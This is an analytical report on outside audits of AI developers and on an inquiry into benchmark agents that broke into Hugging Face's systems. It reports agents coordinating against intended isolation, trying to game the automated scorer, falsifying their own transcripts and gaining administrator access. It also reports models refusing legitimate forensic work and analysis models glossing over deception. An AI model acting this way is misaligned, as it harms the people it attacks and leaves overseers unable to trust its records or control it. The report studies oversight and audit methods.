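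Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence may well be sincere, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, and faster competitors could add to the risk. But it is a less persuasive reason to refuse a parliamentary committee, which could have read the evidence in confidence. In 2025 METR judged for the public whether each type of redaction was justified, but this time it only passed on Anthropic's explanation.

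### How much assurance do these reviews provide?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing audits of AI developers. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor gets progressively deeper access and takes less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

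METR didn't design its reviews to fit this scale, but most of them would rank near the bottom. The October 2026 review was based on a single document from the company and might not reach Level 1. The 2025 pilot fits Level 1 better because METR asked for additional evidence and tried to corroborate the answers. METR's access in the November assessment might qualify as Level 2, but the assessment covered one question for eleven weeks. None of the reviews comes close to Level 4. METR said the pilot's methods wouldn't work against a developer who tried to game the review.

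Some critics doubt that METR could ever provide strong assurance. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company, with access like that of employees, and compared the arrangement to supervision in banking. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. A bank supervisor has legal powers, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it does accept free use of the companies' models, which Gyges regards as a form of compensation.

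The point about authority is hard to dispute, because METR can publish criticism but can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document or delay a release. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR's repeated agreement that the risk was low is weak evidence either way, since a captured reviewer and an honest one would both have agreed if the risk really was low. Its criticism is better evidence of independence. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that the company's evidence was inadequate, or that the company may have crossed a threshold it had publicly denied crossing. But METR has not yet concluded that the risk was high, so outsiders can't tell what it would do if it did.

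### Should open evidence come before audits?

Ajeya Cotra of METR has a different objection to auditing. She argues that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, so producing open evidence about the risks should come first. An auditor can confirm that a company did what it said, but this is of little use when the company's claims are so vague that almost any action would satisfy them.

Reviewers can argue indefinitely about whether a risk is "very low" or "low", and Anthropic's reports changed one to the other while conceding that either was plausible. The acceleration threshold includes a number, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic had said it had not, and METR said it plausibly had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's own view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. A refund limit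 of 0.1% is much easier to audit, because the shop has defined an unauthorised refund and decided how to count them.

METR has proposed a programme along these lines. Instead of only grading a developer's arguments, METR wants to investigate questions that matter to the public directly:

- what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training might be suppressing signs of something worse
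- whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is accelerating the company's progress

The November assessment answered the last of these. It produced new evidence instead of checking somebody else's claim, but most of the important evidence stayed secret. As long as companies consider the most informative data too sensitive to publish, starting with open evidence doesn't avoid the need for trusted auditors who see that data in private and report on it.

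The best argument for auditing now is what audits have already found. METR's checklist led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4. METR's request for details about the survey exposed the miscounted answer, and gathering transcripts for METR uncovered a break-in that had gone unnoticed for seven months. These discoveries happened because an outsider asked for the records behind a statement and the company had to check them. None required a precise top claim.

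Auditors can also make a developer state a claim more precisely. METR could have withheld a verdict on "very low" until Anthropic stated a probability, a period and a type of harm. It could also have asked for a survey option below 1% before the survey took place, when the form was still easy to change. The 16 employees had already answered by the time METR started its official review in March.

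## What could investigators learn from agent records after the Hugging Face incident?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with arguments Anthropic had written. Investigators had no such argument after agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, so they had to work from records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI was testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, until the company cut off their access on 13 July.

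### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had a log of the intruders' actions on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives a later figure of about 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

Working through that many events by hand would usually take days, so Hugging Face had AI models do it in hours. The models reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

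The log covered only Hugging Face's side of the incident. On 16 July the company still didn't know which AI model had attacked it. Investigators recovered only some of the agents' own logs, according to Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, but it took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had released seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

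Investigators also couldn't tell from Hugging Face's log why the agents had attacked. The Decoder reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. The transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, suggest a slightly different motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its classifications carefully.

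A search of all the transcripts also found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Investigators could see that agents had considered it because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which a log of actions would have left out.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

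| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later 285; the full message board only late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to analyse them and the board | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
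| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents on the board | Who wrote to whom, how joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much this search had missed, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Its own larger check suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

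For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more only to an agent. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one message in 100 untraced, the lower bound is about 95.3% (at 95% confidence), so "over 95%" is justified but "well over" is slightly overstated.

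Investigators could make this check because OpenAI could supply two separate records of the same events. The check would have missed agents that communicated only in other places, although the investigators' other searches suggested that such messages were a small minority.

Even the final set of transcripts had gaps. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent parts of their transcripts, and some transcripts ended early. The investigators estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

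The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The investigators would not have needed these estimates if the harness had timestamped each action.

On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system agents had been using to communicate, which erased their earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps. Companies often need to make such repairs quickly, but they can save a copy of the affected system first.

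### What is a transcript worth if agents can falsify it?

On the third visit, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they knew about and more careful falsification would be harder to notice.

The agents had a reason to tamper with the evidence. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI hadn't set up that check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Whenever the investigators saw agents explain why, the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. The same incentive could arise wherever an agent expects its transcript to affect its score.

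Records written by the harness are reliable only if the agent can't interfere with the harness. A hash chain would have preserved a false entry along with the true ones.

Transcripts are still useful, but an auditor should give more weight to entries that count against the agent than to entries that clear it, because an agent has little reason to invent evidence of its own misconduct.

The agents' written reasoning seems to have been more reliable than the record of their actions. The investigators searched for agents planning to doctor their reasoning and found none, but many agents wrote openly about tampering with other parts of the transcript. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, though the investigators weren't sure why. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might be less candid.

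Records made outside an agent's reach are stronger evidence because the agent would have to break into a second system before it could change them to match a false transcript. Keeping records at another company doesn't always protect them. The intruders obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems, so they might have been able to alter a log stored there.

The message board had a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages and thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, but they couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly saved copies somewhere the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have compared them with the final version.

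### Using AI models to read the records

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people couldn't have read them all themselves. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

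GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the others. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act.

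The analysis agents also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't catch any analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

A model from another company could have provided a useful second opinion on a random sample. Hugging Face had in effect done this by using GLM-5.2, though it didn't know at the time whose model had attacked it. Because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, people would still have needed to read some of the sample.

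### Objections to the inquiry

Critics thought the team was too small, had too little time and worked under terms that gave OpenAI too much control. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded unauthorised communication between agents in May, which OpenAI covers in its technical report, and a later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

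OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

Wijk and colleagues replied to some of these concerns in their report. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the free credits, and they praised OpenAI for inviting them back and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

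The investigators' statement about redactions reassures readers about the questions they were allowed to investigate, but it doesn't address the objection that those questions were too narrow. Their admission about the drafting is unusually candid, although readers can't tell which decisions the drafting affected.

The objection about time is harder to dismiss, because the extra visits changed the findings. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially chose to have them publish without it, because collecting the data would take substantial time. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, its report would have omitted the falsified transcripts.

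The investigators largely agreed with critics of their use of GPT-5.6 Sol. They listed this use as a limitation and said they were less confident in their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. They also said the work would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

### The access that future inquiries would need

METR's president, Chris Painter, told the U.S. Senate in September testimony on AI agent incidents that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026). In July, METR had proposed that AI companies track incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder lists the access that METR says those researchers would need, most of which goes beyond what OpenAI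 provided.

| Access METR asks for | What investigators could learn from it | What the Hugging Face inquiry had |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did, and in what order | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
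| Interviews with staff | How the company ran the tests and selected the records | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI classifiers run over the training data | How often similar incidents occurred during training | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would help separate a cause from something that merely appears in the same records. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't even rerun the main model with the message board removed to see how it behaved.

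METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Outside investigators could therefore run the model only if OpenAI made it available again.
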